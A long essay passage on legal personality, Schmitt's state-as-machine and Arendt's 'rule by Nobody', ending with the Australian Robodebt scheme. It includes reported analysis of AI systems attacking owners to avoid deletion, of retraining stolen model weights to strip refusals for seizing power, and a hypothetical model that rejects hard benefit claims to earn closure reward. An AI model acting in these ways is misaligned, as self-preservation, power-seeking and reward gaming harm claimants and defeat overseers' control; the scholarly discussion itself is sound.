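Maitland thought France showed where this way of thinking led. In August 1792 the revolutionary assembly declared that a truly free state should not allow any corporation within it, even one devoted to public teaching. At the start of the twentieth century it was still an offence to belong to an unauthorised association of more than twenty people. Partnerships for profit were exempt, so the state treated charities with more suspicion than businesses. An association could get a licence from the local prefect fairly easily, but this did not make it a legal person, and in a lawsuit it could be treated as a mere collection of individuals. This also harmed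 its neighbours, who thought they had been dealing with a single responsible body.

### How English groups managed without the state

Maitland admired Gierke and translated part of his history as *Political Theories of the Middle Age*. But he noticed that English lawyers had hardly needed a theory of groups, because they had the trust. Trustees legally own property but must use it for someone else's benefit or for a set purpose. As Maitland explains in *The Unincorporated Body*, a club with no charter could therefore have trustees hold its land. If a neighbour moved the fence, the trustees sued as ordinary owners, and nobody had to ask whether the club was a person.

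Maitland's *Trust and Corporation* (1904) gives examples of groups whose property was held by trustees, including the Jockey Club, which acquired Newmarket Heath, the London Library, with more than 200,000 books, and the Inns of Court, the societies to which English barristers belong. Henry VIII tried to stop such arrangements in 1532 because lords collected certain payments when a landowner died, and a group of trustees that kept replacing its members never died. Elizabethan lawyers decided that his statute applied only to gifts for superstitious purposes. Maitland suspected that they were not quite impartial, since their own Inns held land in this way.

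Businesses used trusts too. Some sold shares without a charter, and courts reluctantly accepted contracts in which a creditor agreed to claim only on a company's funds. In 1862 Parliament allowed any seven people with a lawful purpose to form a corporation by registering it, without an official's approval. Maitland called this a capitulation, and it does make the concession theory look odd, because the state could no longer refuse what it was supposedly granting. The theory still seems partly right, because a company needs the law to limit its liability to people who have no contract with it, such as a pedestrian run over by its cart.

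Maitland thought English lawyers were worst at describing the largest group, the state. They spoke of the king instead, which led to strange results. After the rebellion of 1715, the Crown took over the estates of Lord Derwentwater, a convicted traitor whose tenants had customarily made a payment when their lord died. Their new lord was the king in his political capacity, who never died, so in 1738 Parliament had to pass an act making the tenants pay on a king's death as if he were a private person. Maitland wanted lawyers to admit that the Crown was a corporation of many people, with the king at its head.

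Maitland's best argument for taking groups seriously was a puzzle about who owes the national debt of an imaginary state, Nusquamia. No single Nusquamian owes a share, and saying that they owe the money "collectively" does not help, because "the largest 'collection' of zeros is only zero". He concluded that when *n* people form an organised body, lawyers must count *n* + 1 persons. He left it to philosophers to say what the extra person was, but suspected that a fiction nobody can do without is "very like the simple truth".

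But a debtor does not need a will, so Nusquamia could owe the money on Savigny's theory too.

### A union and a church in court

In August 1900 workers on the Taff Vale Railway in South Wales went on strike with the support of their union, the Amalgamated Society of Railway Servants. The company brought in replacements, the strikers picketed, and the company sued the union. The union's lawyers argued that it could not be sued because it was neither a human being nor a corporation. Mr Justice Farwell disagreed, reasoning that Parliament had allowed registered unions to own property and act through agents, and could not have meant them to do so without being liable for the harm they caused. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, but the House of Lords restored it in July 1901. The union paid £23,000 in damages, plus legal costs.

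The unions wanted to be independent bodies, but after the case it appeared that such bodies could lose their strike funds. In the House of Commons in 1904, the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, called unions corporations, and an opposition lawyer objected that they were not. "I know," Balfour replied. "I am talking English, not law." Parliament protected union funds from such lawsuits in the Trade Disputes Act of 1906.

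The Free Church of Scotland had broken away from the established church in 1843 in protest at outside control over the choice of ministers. It still believed that a state ought to support a church. In 1900 its assembly voted by 643 to 27 to unite with the United Presbyterians, most of whom rejected state support. The minority refused to join and claimed all the old church's property, which the House of Lords awarded to them in August 1904. Most of the judges ruled that the property was held in trust for the church's original principles, which the majority had no power to change. The minority had far too few ministers to use the buildings, and in 1905 Parliament appointed commissioners to divide the property.

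Maitland complained that the dead hand had fallen on the living body "with a resounding slap". The trust had sheltered English groups from the state, but in this case it let judges decide what a church was allowed to believe. If the Free Church was a real person, it should have been able to change its mind, as other persons do. But that argument works only if the majority of 643 were the church. The minority of 27 said that they were the church, and a donor who had given money to support the old doctrine might have agreed.

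### Churches and unions against the sovereign

John Neville Figgis, an Anglican priest and historian influenced by Maitland, made the Free Church case central to his *Churches in the Modern State* (1913). He argued that a church has a life of its own and can develop without the state's permission, and that the state should recognise this life rather than claim to have granted it. He described society as a community of communities, in which the state's task was to keep the smaller groups from harming one another.

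Harold Laski, a young socialist who taught at Harvard during the First World War, went further and treated the state as one association among many, which had to compete with churches and unions for people's loyalty. A strike in South Wales gave him some evidence. In July 1915 about 200,000 miners stopped work although the government had forbidden it, and within a week ministers conceded most of their demands. But the strike shows that a government at war could not do without coal, and it would have been just as helpless if the miners had belonged to no union and had all stayed at home.

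The pluralists Figgis and Laski drew conclusions that group personality does not support. One real person can have authority over another, as a magistrate has over a burglar. The state is also a group, and Runciman (2009), in *Maitland and the real personality of associations*, notes that Maitland's 1903 lecture was about the state as well as the associations within it. If a union has a will of its own, the state presumably has one too, and it can enforce that will with an army. Gierke himself placed the state above other groups. Ernest Barker, who translated more of Gierke's work in 1934, warned that treating groups as real persons would produce a living Leviathan, whereas Hobbes had built only an automaton.

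The pluralists had a better argument. A state that dictates a church's doctrine interferes with the consciences of the church's members, and this is a reason for restraint whether or not the church is a person.

### Dewey's way out

The American philosopher John Dewey thought the search for the essence of a person was a mistake. In a 1926 article, he argued that "person" in law means whatever the law makes it mean. The theories could not settle cases, because lawyers had used each one to argue opposite sides. The fiction theory had protected towns from excommunication but also helped kings suppress guilds. Dewey observed that courts managed perfectly well, "sometimes without any conception or theory at all" (quoted in Chesterman 2026, *From Slaves to Synths*). He advised courts to ask what would follow from giving a given body a particular right or duty.

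Taff Vale supports his view, because Farwell did not have to decide whether unions have wills, and a believer in any of the three theories could have accepted Farwell's reasoning. The Free Church case is harder, because a judge could list every consequence of both rulings and still not know whether to prefer the wishes of dead donors or those of the living majority.

Dewey did set one limit. He saw no point in giving rights and duties to something like a tree, which would behave the same way with or without them.

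### Legal personality for AI

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman thinks a state could make robots legal persons but that none should at present. If a self-driving car were a legal person and injured a cyclist, its manufacturer could tell the cyclist to sue the car, which owns nothing. He adds that trade does not require robots to be legal persons, since courts can already enforce contracts that software makes on someone's behalf.

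In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting some AI systems own property. They have in mind future systems that outperform people at most valuable work and pursue goals nobody intended. The owner of such a system may delete it, so the system has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack before it does. In the paper's model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets a payoff of 5,000, and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

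Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. If a trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized. The remedy is close to Dewey's approach because it depends on how a system would behave, not on whether it is conscious. Unlike a tree, an AI system that bargains would act differently if it had rights. But the remedy works only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy might prefer to take the energy people live on.

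In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) worries that AI could acquire a corporation's rights by a less direct route. After a teenager who had used the chatbot service Character.AI died by suicide, the parents sued the company. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech whatever its source, including speech by corporations. The judge, Anne Conway, was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Ehrett would treat AI systems as products and hold their makers liable for defects. He points out that early American business corporations had only the powers their charters gave them, as the concession theory holds.

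In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish persons the law creates, such as companies, from persons it recognises, such as human beings. They add that companies are real even though they are created, as money is. Gierke would have classed companies with human beings, as persons the law recognises.

The comparison between AI systems and corporations fails most clearly over membership. Savigny's hospital has governors, Gierke's village has villagers, and Maitland's formula starts with *n* people, but a program has makers and users and no members. Chesterman observes that people can trace a company's decisions to human beings, while an AI system's actions may be obscure even to those who built it. The example of Gierke's village therefore doesn't support AI personality. Someone who thought an AI system was a real person would need evidence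 that the system itself had aims. Such evidence could be easier to find for an AI system than for a village, whose decisions may be nothing more than its villagers' votes.

It is also unclear what the person would be. Ehrett asks whether the responsible party is the chatbot or the underlying model, which runs across many data centres. Ulpian could explain how a town stays the same when its inhabitants change, but he did not have to consider copies. If an AI agent borrows £1,000 and its operator then makes ten copies of it, the lender needs to know whether they all owe the money or only the original does, and it may be impossible to tell which is the original. Legislators could require each agent to have its own bank account and an entry in a public register. The register would then determine which agent was the debtor, and the state would be deciding who counts as a person, much as the concession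 theory holds.

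## Carl Schmitt on the state as a neutral machine

Laski welcomed a world in which unions and churches competed with the state for people's loyalty. The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) thought this competition destroyed states. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he argued that a people exists politically only if it can decide who its enemies are and fight them. Suppose a union is strong enough to prevent a war that the government wants, but cannot declare one itself. Then nobody in the country can decide to go to war, and Schmitt concluded that the country is no longer a political unit.

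Schmitt was writing in the last years of the Weimar Republic, when communist and fascist gangs fought in German streets. He joined the Nazi Party in May 1933, a few months after Hitler took office, and defended the regime in several works, some of them antisemitic. In 1936 an SS newspaper attacked him and he lost his influence, though he kept his professorship in Berlin. The Allies detained him for eighteen months after the war but never charged him, and he never held a university post again.

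### No neutral ground

In his 1929 lecture *The Age of Neutralizations and Depoliticizations*, Schmitt described four centuries in which Europeans had looked for something they could agree on. After fighting over theology in the sixteenth century, they turned to metaphysics and natural science in the seventeenth, morality in the eighteenth and economics in the nineteenth. Each subject seemed neutral at first, but people soon fought over it too. Liberals had expected trade to replace war, for example, but governments learned to use embargoes and credit cutoffs as weapons.

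Schmitt rejected the hope, held by many people by the 1920s, that technology would finally be neutral ground. Even a Catholic and a communist who disagreed about justice could agree on whether a radio worked, and the post office, in Schmitt's example, delivered packages whatever was in them. But Schmitt argued that anyone can use technology as a weapon, and that "precisely because it serves all, it is not neutral." Someone other than the inventor decided how each invention was used. The printing press, he noted, had led to freedom of the press, while in his own day a monopoly controlled radio and censors controlled film.

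Schmitt accepted that technology was neutral in the sense that any side could use it, as a rifle fires for either army, but he denied that it was neutral in the sense that it could bring peace. Because a rifle works equally well for both armies, it cannot settle what they are fighting about.

### The first machine of the technical age

Schmitt applied this reasoning to the state in *The State as Mechanism in Hobbes and Descartes* (1937) and the book *The Leviathan in the State Theory of Thomas Hobbes* (1938). Descartes had described the human body as a machine with a soul. On Schmitt's reading, Hobbes gave the "huge man" of the state the same design, with the sovereign as its soul. Schmitt thought this was the decisive step, because once people saw the state as something humans had calculated and built, the later progress from clocks to steam engines and electric motors required no new idea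 of what a state was. He therefore called the state the first product of the age of technology.

McCormick (1994) explains in *Fear, Technology, and the State* that Schmitt found three Leviathans in Hobbes: a monster that frightens people, a person who represents them, and a machine. Hobbes meant them to work together, but over time the monster and the person faded and left only the machine.

People judge a machine by whether it works. A tax office that collects efficiently for a king can collect just as efficiently for the parliament that deposes him. Schmitt considered a machine-like state equally neutral whether it tolerated every religion or persecuted all but one, because it "either functions or does not function." Its laws are valid, whatever they command, if officials followed the right procedure. Schmitt observed that liberals and communists, who agreed on little else, both saw the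 state as an apparatus that very different political groups could use.

Hobbes gave the state the task of keeping people safe and released them from obedience if it failed, so his state was not neutral in this way. Schmitt knew this, and thought later generations had removed even that purpose. He traced this change to a concession Hobbes made about private belief.

### The crack

Hobbes held that the sovereign decides whether an event publicly counts as a miracle. Subjects must outwardly accept the decision but may privately disbelieve it. Schmitt called this freedom of private belief a "barely visible crack" in the theory of the state.

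Schmitt thought the private freedom Hobbes allowed had weakened the state in stages. Hobbes had put public peace first, but later writers made protecting private freedom the state's purpose. Churches, unions and parties used that freedom to organise, and demanded that the state stay neutral between them. Eventually they competed to control the state and used its laws and police for their own ends. By then, Schmitt wrote, the state was "already dead from within." The frontispiece of his book shows a beached whale surrounded by fishermen who have harpooned it.

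Schmitt's student, the historian Reinhart Koselleck, developed the idea. He described the individual conscience as a remnant of the state of nature that Hobbes had left inside an otherwise finished state.

### What survives without the antisemitism

In 1938, the year Nazis burned synagogues across Germany, Schmitt published an account that blamed Jewish thinkers for undermining Hobbes's state. He accused "the Jew" Spinoza of noticing and widening the gap Hobbes had left in the state's authority by allowing freedom of private belief. He also accused Friedrich Julius Stahl, a nineteenth-century conservative who had converted to Christianity, of belonging to a "Jewish front", and deliberately used the Jewish surname Stahl had given up.

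Schmitt's account is also bad history. Hobbes had said openly that private belief was free, so nobody needed to discover a hidden weakness. John Locke, a Christian, also argued that governments exist to protect individual freedom, and one could tell the same story about him. Urbanomic's *Leviathan Rots* criticises Schmitt for treating liberal theory as a disease that attacked Hobbes's state, when liberal theory owes much to Hobbes himself.

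Schmitt's argument about the machine does not depend on any of this. A state that will work for any group that controls it is open to capture, whatever the religion of its critics. But Schmitt blamed the capture on a conspiracy, and without it he has much less of an explanation of how the capture happened.

Schmitt's Nazi membership casts more doubt on his remedy. He wanted a state that stood above society and alone decided who the enemy was, and during the Weimar Republic he had wanted the president to fill this role. The jurist Hans Kelsen asked what would stop such a president from taking sides. McCormick finds no answer in Schmitt's work before or after 1933, and argues that Schmitt encouraged the capture of the state that he warned against. Schmitt strongly wanted the Social Democrats and Communists to lose, so on his own theory their enemies were the state's friends. His 1938 book may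 contain a veiled criticism of the Nazis as a faction that had seized the state machine, a seizure he had helped to justify.

The seizure was also less simple than changing a machine's operator. In April 1933 the new government passed a law to dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents from the civil service. It would not have needed to remove the opponents if officials had not cared who gave the orders. But most officials stayed and worked for the regime, so Schmitt was largely right that one group could take over a state built by another.

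### Strauss and McCormick

The philosopher Leo Strauss published notes on *The Concept of the Political* in 1932. Schmitt thought well enough of Strauss's work to help him get a fellowship to continue it abroad. Strauss argued that Hobbes was the wrong ally for Schmitt. Schmitt wanted a state that could require its people to be ready to die, but Hobbes had given each person a right to life that came before the state and limited what it could demand. Strauss therefore considered Hobbes the founder of liberalism.

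Strauss also noticed that Schmitt valued the readiness to fight without saying what was worth fighting for. He called this "a liberalism with the opposite polarity," because Schmitt respected any serious conviction whose holder was prepared for war, much as a liberal tolerates any honest conviction whose holder keeps the peace.

Strauss's objection also weakens Schmitt's argument about the machine, although Strauss made it six years before Schmitt's book on Hobbes. Schmitt complained that a machine can serve any purpose, but so can the sovereign decision he defended. A government can be certain who its enemies are and still be wrong, and Schmitt offers no standard for judging whether it is.

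In 1932 Schmitt still hoped to keep the fear in Hobbes's theory and do without the machinery. By 1938 he had conceded that this had not proved possible historically. McCormick objects that it was never possible, because a modern ruler who wants to keep millions of people in awe needs technical means of reaching them. He cites the critic Walter Benjamin's observation in 1936 that fascists were using an apparatus to manufacture ritual. An attempt to replace technology with myth was therefore likely to increase both.

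McCormick also defends the idea of the state as a tool. If the state alone may judge whether it is protecting people, they lose their reason for submitting to it. People who regard the state as a tool can at least ask whether it is protecting them.

### Whether private belief undid the state

Stanton (2011), in *Hobbes and Schmitt*, accepts much of Schmitt's reading but argues that the individualism Schmitt found in Hobbes is an illusion. Hobbes says that even people who were not consulted about setting up the sovereign must submit to the decision or remain in a state of war, where anyone may justly kill them. Their subjection therefore depends much less on individual choice than the language of covenants suggests.

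Ulrich Steinvorth, whom Stanton criticises, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks the principle that gives the sovereign absolute power also gives each subject rights that nobody can revoke. If he is right, Hobbes's state was unstable from the start, and Hobbes's remarks on miracles did little to destabilise it.

Even if Schmitt read Hobbes correctly, a person who silently disbelieves in a miracle has not organised any opposition to the state. A party needs meetings, newspapers and money, and Hobbes let the sovereign control publications and forbid dangerous gatherings. London's militia had already turned against the king in 1642, nine years before *Leviathan* appeared. Schmitt could reply, as Koselleck argued, that people with freedom of conscience gradually learned to judge the state by their own standards. That may help to explain the eighteenth century, but it explains less about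 Weimar, where several of the groups fighting over the state had private armies.

### Theorems and miracles

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About ten thousand AI agents produced it in 88 hours. The solution was 166 pages long, with 616,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Gamburd used Schmitt's 1938 book to explain what troubled him about the solution.

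Gamburd proposes replacing "miracle" with "theorem" in Schmitt's account of miracles, and the sovereign with whoever certifies proofs. He argues that if mathematicians accept a result that none of them can understand, they hold it on authority, as medieval believers held articles of faith. He also sees Schmitt's neutral machine in the Lean certificate, which passes or fails without showing why the theorem is true. People can presumably still read the OpenAI proof, so he worries more about later proofs that may be too long or too strange for any human to follow.

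The comparison with miracles goes too far. A subject could not test a miracle that the sovereign had declared, but anyone with a suitable computer can run the checker, and OpenAI cannot make a false proof pass by insisting that it is correct. Gamburd argues more convincingly that mathematicians want to understand a theorem as well as know that it is true, but a mathematician can lack that understanding without being under anyone's command.

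Schmitt regretted the freedom that Hobbes left to private believers, but Gamburd calls it "the whole of the good news." Mathematicians can refuse to treat a result as part of mathematics until somebody understands it, and Gamburd thinks AI companies need their recognition. He advises mathematicians to play the companies off against one another and reward whichever respects their practices. But Hobbes's believers were free only in private and still had to say the right words in public. A journal that rejects a proof acts publicly, as Hobbes's sovereign does when he rules on a miracle. Gamburd also calls the mathematical community sovereign, and that description suits his proposal better.

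Other theorists have turned to Schmitt to counter rule by algorithms, because he insisted that somebody has to decide. In *Automatic Leviathan*, Guilhot (2020) doubts that Schmitt can serve this purpose. Guilhot argues that in the 1960s and 1970s, models of political decisions drawn from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, helped support the idea of politics as a separate realm. If so, computers and sovereign decisions are less opposed than these theorists suppose.

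### Whether a trained model is neutral

Schmitt's post office delivers a package without opening it, but an AI model has to process a request before it can answer. Its developers train it to prefer some answers and to refuse some requests, so two people using the same model may get different amounts of help, depending on what they want.

An AI model comes closer to being neutral between owners, because someone who obtains its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, can often retrain it to drop its refusals and pursue other purposes. This is much like Schmitt's captured machine, and is one reason people worry about someone using AI to seize power.

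Urbanomic's *The State as Simulation* describes Hobbes's state as literally an artificial intelligence, with a will and reason of its own. The machine that Schmitt described in 1938 has no purposes until a group takes control of it. Trained models don't fully fit either description. Gamburd quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that AI is "grown more than designed" and that its behaviour can't be fully described. If even a model's developers can't fully describe what it will do, a new owner can't be sure of controlling everything it does.

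Suppose a minister takes over a benefits office and has a model trained to clear its backlog, with a reward for each case it closes. The model might learn that the quickest way to close a difficult case is to reject it. By Schmitt's test the machine functions, since the backlog disappears. But the minister may have wanted the claims decided correctly, or decided in favour of political supporters, and in either case the model is pursuing a goal that nobody chose.

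## Hannah Arendt on bureaucracy as rule by Nobody

Schmitt worried about who would capture the state machine and said little about the clerks inside it. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) had already described them in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously. In a modern office, according to Weber, officials work from written files and general rules. They qualify by training, draw a salary and, unlike many earlier officeholders, do not own their posts. They should decide without anger or affection, so that someone who applies for a pension gets the same answer from any clerk. Weber thought such an office outperformed older kinds of administration much as a machine outperforms handwork.

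Weber called the single official a cog in a mechanism that never stops moving. The official can't start or stop it, and another trained person can take over the job. He observed that an enemy who occupies a country can keep its civil service running by changing only the people at the top.

In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber held that the politician at the top must answer personally for what he does. He said that an official who disagrees with an order should object but, if his superior insists, should carry it out as if he agreed with it. This division of labour needs a politician who will accept responsibility, and Weber complained that officials had really governed Germany since Bismarck's fall.

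### How Nobody came to rule

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a political theorist who fled Germany in 1933, first wrote about bureaucracy as a way of governing colonies. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022), she argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that bureaucracy in India, Egypt and Algeria was a new form of government, through which Europeans dominated foreign peoples without legal restraint. One of her examples was Lord Cromer, Britain's consul general in Egypt from 1883 to 1907, who ran the country from behind its official ruler.

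Cromer was an identifiable ruler, even if he preferred to stay out of sight. When Arendt wrote in *Origins* of a country that nobody ruled, she meant France, where she thought people put up with their officials without ever letting them govern. In her view, this led to inefficiency and annoyance rather than oppression.

By *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt had changed her mind about what rule by nobody could do. She argued that modern governments treated a nation as one huge household, whose managers look after everyone's needs. If running a country is housekeeping, each question seems to have a correct answer that experts can calculate, and nobody appears to be deciding anything. She called bureaucracy the last stage of government in the nation-state, as absolute monarchy had been the first, and warned that rule by nobody could be among the cruellest kinds of rule.

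Suppose a city refuses a baker a licence. The clerk followed a form based on a regulation, and the committee that drafted the regulation has since disbanded. The baker cannot find anyone who decided to keep her shop shut, but the police will close it if she opens it, so she is as much under someone's power as if a king had signed the order.

In *On Violence* (1970), in a passage reprinted by The New York Review of Books, Arendt wrote that "the rule by Nobody is not no-rule" and called it "a tyranny without a tyrant". Political thinkers had traditionally defined tyranny as government that does not have to account for itself. By that definition, Arendt argued, rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical government, because no one can be asked for an account. She used this argument to explain why students around the world were rebelling against "the system". *Tyranny of Nobody*, in First Things, quotes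 her remark that it had become "impossible to localize responsibility and to identify the enemy".

Bureaucracy is worse than tyranny only in that its subjects have no identifiable ruler to petition or plot against. Most people would still prefer it, because a tyrant can have a subject shot for petitioning him.

### The cog in court

In 1961 an Israeli court tried Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Arendt reported on the trial for *The New Yorker* and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* in 1963. The book caused a furious dispute, and she replied to some of her critics the next year in a lecture, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*. In it she answered the defence that an official was only a cog.

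Arendt thinks political scientists are right to describe officials as cogs, because they have to treat officials as replaceable to explain how a state works. From that point of view, the defendants in the postwar trials were telling the truth when they said that somebody else would have done the job.

A court has to ask whether the defendant, a particular person with a name and a date of birth, committed the crime. He cannot plead that someone else would otherwise have done it, just as a burglar cannot plead that the house was going to be robbed anyway. If he says that the system did it, the court can ask "why, if you please, did you become a cog". If he blames other people, he has to name them, and they become possible defendants too. Arendt lets the court consider the system as a circumstance, as it might consider a thief's poverty, but not as an excuse.

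Arendt also denied that officials merely obey. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014) quotes her as saying that "there is no such thing as obedience in political and moral matters." In her view, children obey, but an adult who carries out a policy supports it, and the policy fails without enough support. She says much the same to Eichmann in the imaginary verdict at the end of *Eichmann in Jerusalem*. Hobbes had blamed only the person who gave a wicked order, not the magistrate bound to carry it out, whereas Arendt blames both.

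This asks a great deal of officials, as Arendt admitted. Courts usually expect a soldier to refuse an obviously unlawful order, but in Nazi Germany the murders were lawful. She says the orders that seemed obviously unlawful to Eichmann were the ones Himmler gave in the autumn of 1944 to *stop* the deportations.

Arendt distinguished guilt from what she called political responsibility, which every government assumes for its predecessors' actions. Napoleon accepted responsibility for everything France had done since Saint Louis, and the British Treasury repaid loans from 1752. But Arendt insisted that guilt belongs to individuals. She thought innocent Germans who declared themselves guilty after the war had helped the real criminals, because "where all are guilty, no one is." The canonist Johannes Teutonicus had reasoned similarly when he refused to let new canons inherit their predecessors'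 excommunication.

The phrase "rule by Nobody" does not fit her most famous case well. In the same lecture she says that Hitler alone could make decisions in the Third Reich and was therefore the only person with full political responsibility. The phrase better describes an ordinary civil service, or the way Hitler's officials liked to see their own work, than a state in which a tyrant makes the decisions.

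### Whether Eichmann was a cog

The philosopher Bettina Stangneth disputes Arendt's picture of Eichmann. *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on conversations he had in Argentina in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS, and other sympathisers. In them he boasted about his work and regretted that the Nazis had not killed all the Jews they had counted in Europe. He described himself as both a cautious bureaucrat and a fanatical fighter. In Jerusalem he presented himself only as the bureaucrat, and Stangneth thinks he deceived Arendt. Elbe, in *Herrschaft des Niemand*, adds that Arendt probably saw what she already believed, because she had been describing this type of administrative murderer since 1945.

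Stangneth's evidence is strong, and it weakens Arendt's claim that Eichmann did not really think about what he was doing. It does not weaken her answer to the cog defence, because that defence was a lie if Eichmann was a fanatic and no excuse even if he was only a clerk.

### The official at the counter

Another objection is that officials are less like cogs than Weber and Arendt supposed. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied workers such as police officers, teachers and welfare staff. They have more cases than they can handle, and the rules don't settle all of them. They therefore have to decide whom to help and how thoroughly to look into each case, and these decisions effectively become the policy for the people they deal with.

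Discretion gives people somebody to argue with, though a caseworker may also use it to punish people she dislikes. Arendt was writing about a "fully developed bureaucracy", and Lipsky's work suggests that few offices had become one. In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme that came much closer.

### How Robodebt made debts

Australians on many benefits must report what they earn each fortnight, and the law bases each payment on that fortnight's income. The tax office holds employers' figures, which often cover a whole year. For years, officials at the Department of Human Services had treated a mismatch between the reported earnings and the tax office's figures as a reason to check a file. They examined about 20,000 files a year, contacting recipients and, if necessary, asking employers for details.

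Robodebt left out most of this work. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to summon witnesses, described the method in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Recipients were told to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, or only agreed that the yearly total was right, the system spread that total evenly across the fortnights and treated each share as what they had earned in that fortnight.

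Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then goes on benefits and earns nothing. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The system spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 for each, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight, the system calculates that the government overpaid her by A$175 in each of those 13 fortnights and bills her for A$2,275, although she owes nothing. It could also add a 10 per cent penalty.

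To contest the debt, a person might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The letters' designers left off the compliance division's phone number so that recipients would have to go online.

The planners identified 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years. The budget package containing the scheme was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through these debts. After the full online launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

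The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the net cost to the government at about A$565 million. Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public* also reports that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

### The people who warned

Many people inside the government had seen the problem. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) says that a 2014 analysis by the Human Services department found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount its staff calculated by hand. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

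In *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Macdonald (2023) lists many other warnings. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, called the proposal flawed. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who handled cases, wrote to her supervisor that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed: "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act." A year later she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of her department, because she feared others were misleading Campbell about the scheme.

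Outside checks did little better. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears complaints against official decisions, set aside a number of the debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but otherwise carried on as before, and this was easier because the tribunal did not publish the rulings. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that the method was not permissible, and nobody there had it finalised. The government gave way only in November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt by itself.

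### What the inquiries found about individuals

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and named individuals, as Arendt thought courts should. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had set out to mislead Cabinet. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said the way officials assessed income would not change. The commission could not conclude that two of Withnell's subordinates, who had helped remove the reference to averaging, intended to mislead anyone.

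It also criticised ministers, finding that Alan Tudge had used the media to discourage criticism and that Christian Porter should have asked his department for its legal advice, the Goulburn Post reports. A separate public service taskforce found that 12 officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including one for creating a culture that kept people from raising problems.

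The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading officials at Social Services, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, had done so by misleading the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister.

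The two inquiries differed most about what people had believed. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved thought the scheme no longer needed a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that several officials had come to believe this, because the department had long used averaging as a last resort. It agreed there had been serious maladministration, but said that such conduct is often not corruption.

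It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because their key admissions to the inquiry could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, from whose bank account the government had taken A$11,500 in 2017, called the decision "grossly disappointing".

The most common objection to Arendt is that bureaucracies have heads. Morrison was such a head, but he did not know what he was approving. His budget submission contained 51 proposals, and the committee of ministers met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. He relied on a short summary and on his department's assurance that no new law was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought any competent minister would have done the same, and blamed the departments for not advising him properly. Weber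 expected responsibility to pass up from officials to a politician, but here it passed back down to officials, several of whom had honestly misunderstood the law.

Morrison still played a part, because a minister can make a bad scheme much more likely without choosing its details. He had publicly promised to be a tough "welfare cop" and told officials he wanted savings, and the Royal Commission thought the proposal matched exactly what he had asked for.

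### Whether automation removed responsibility or hid it

Across the scheme as a whole, automation mostly hid responsibility. People had programmed the computer to divide yearly totals by the number of fortnights, and other people decided to leave off the phone number and hold back the legal advice. But the Royal Commission needed 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents to identify them. A recipient who opened a debt notice in 2016 found no explanation of the sum. For that recipient, Arendt's complaint that "there is nobody left with whom one could argue" was close to literally true. The writer Dan Davies has since called arrangements like this "accountability sinks".

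Automation did, however, remove the officer who judged each debt. Under the old procedure, an officer had to look at the student's file and conclude that she owed money. If the officer was careless or dishonest, a particular person had wronged her. Under Robodebt, nobody may ever have looked at her file. Withnell can answer for misleading his colleagues, but neither he nor anyone else judged her case. Nor was there an officer to notice, as Taylor did, that the file contained evidence against the debt.

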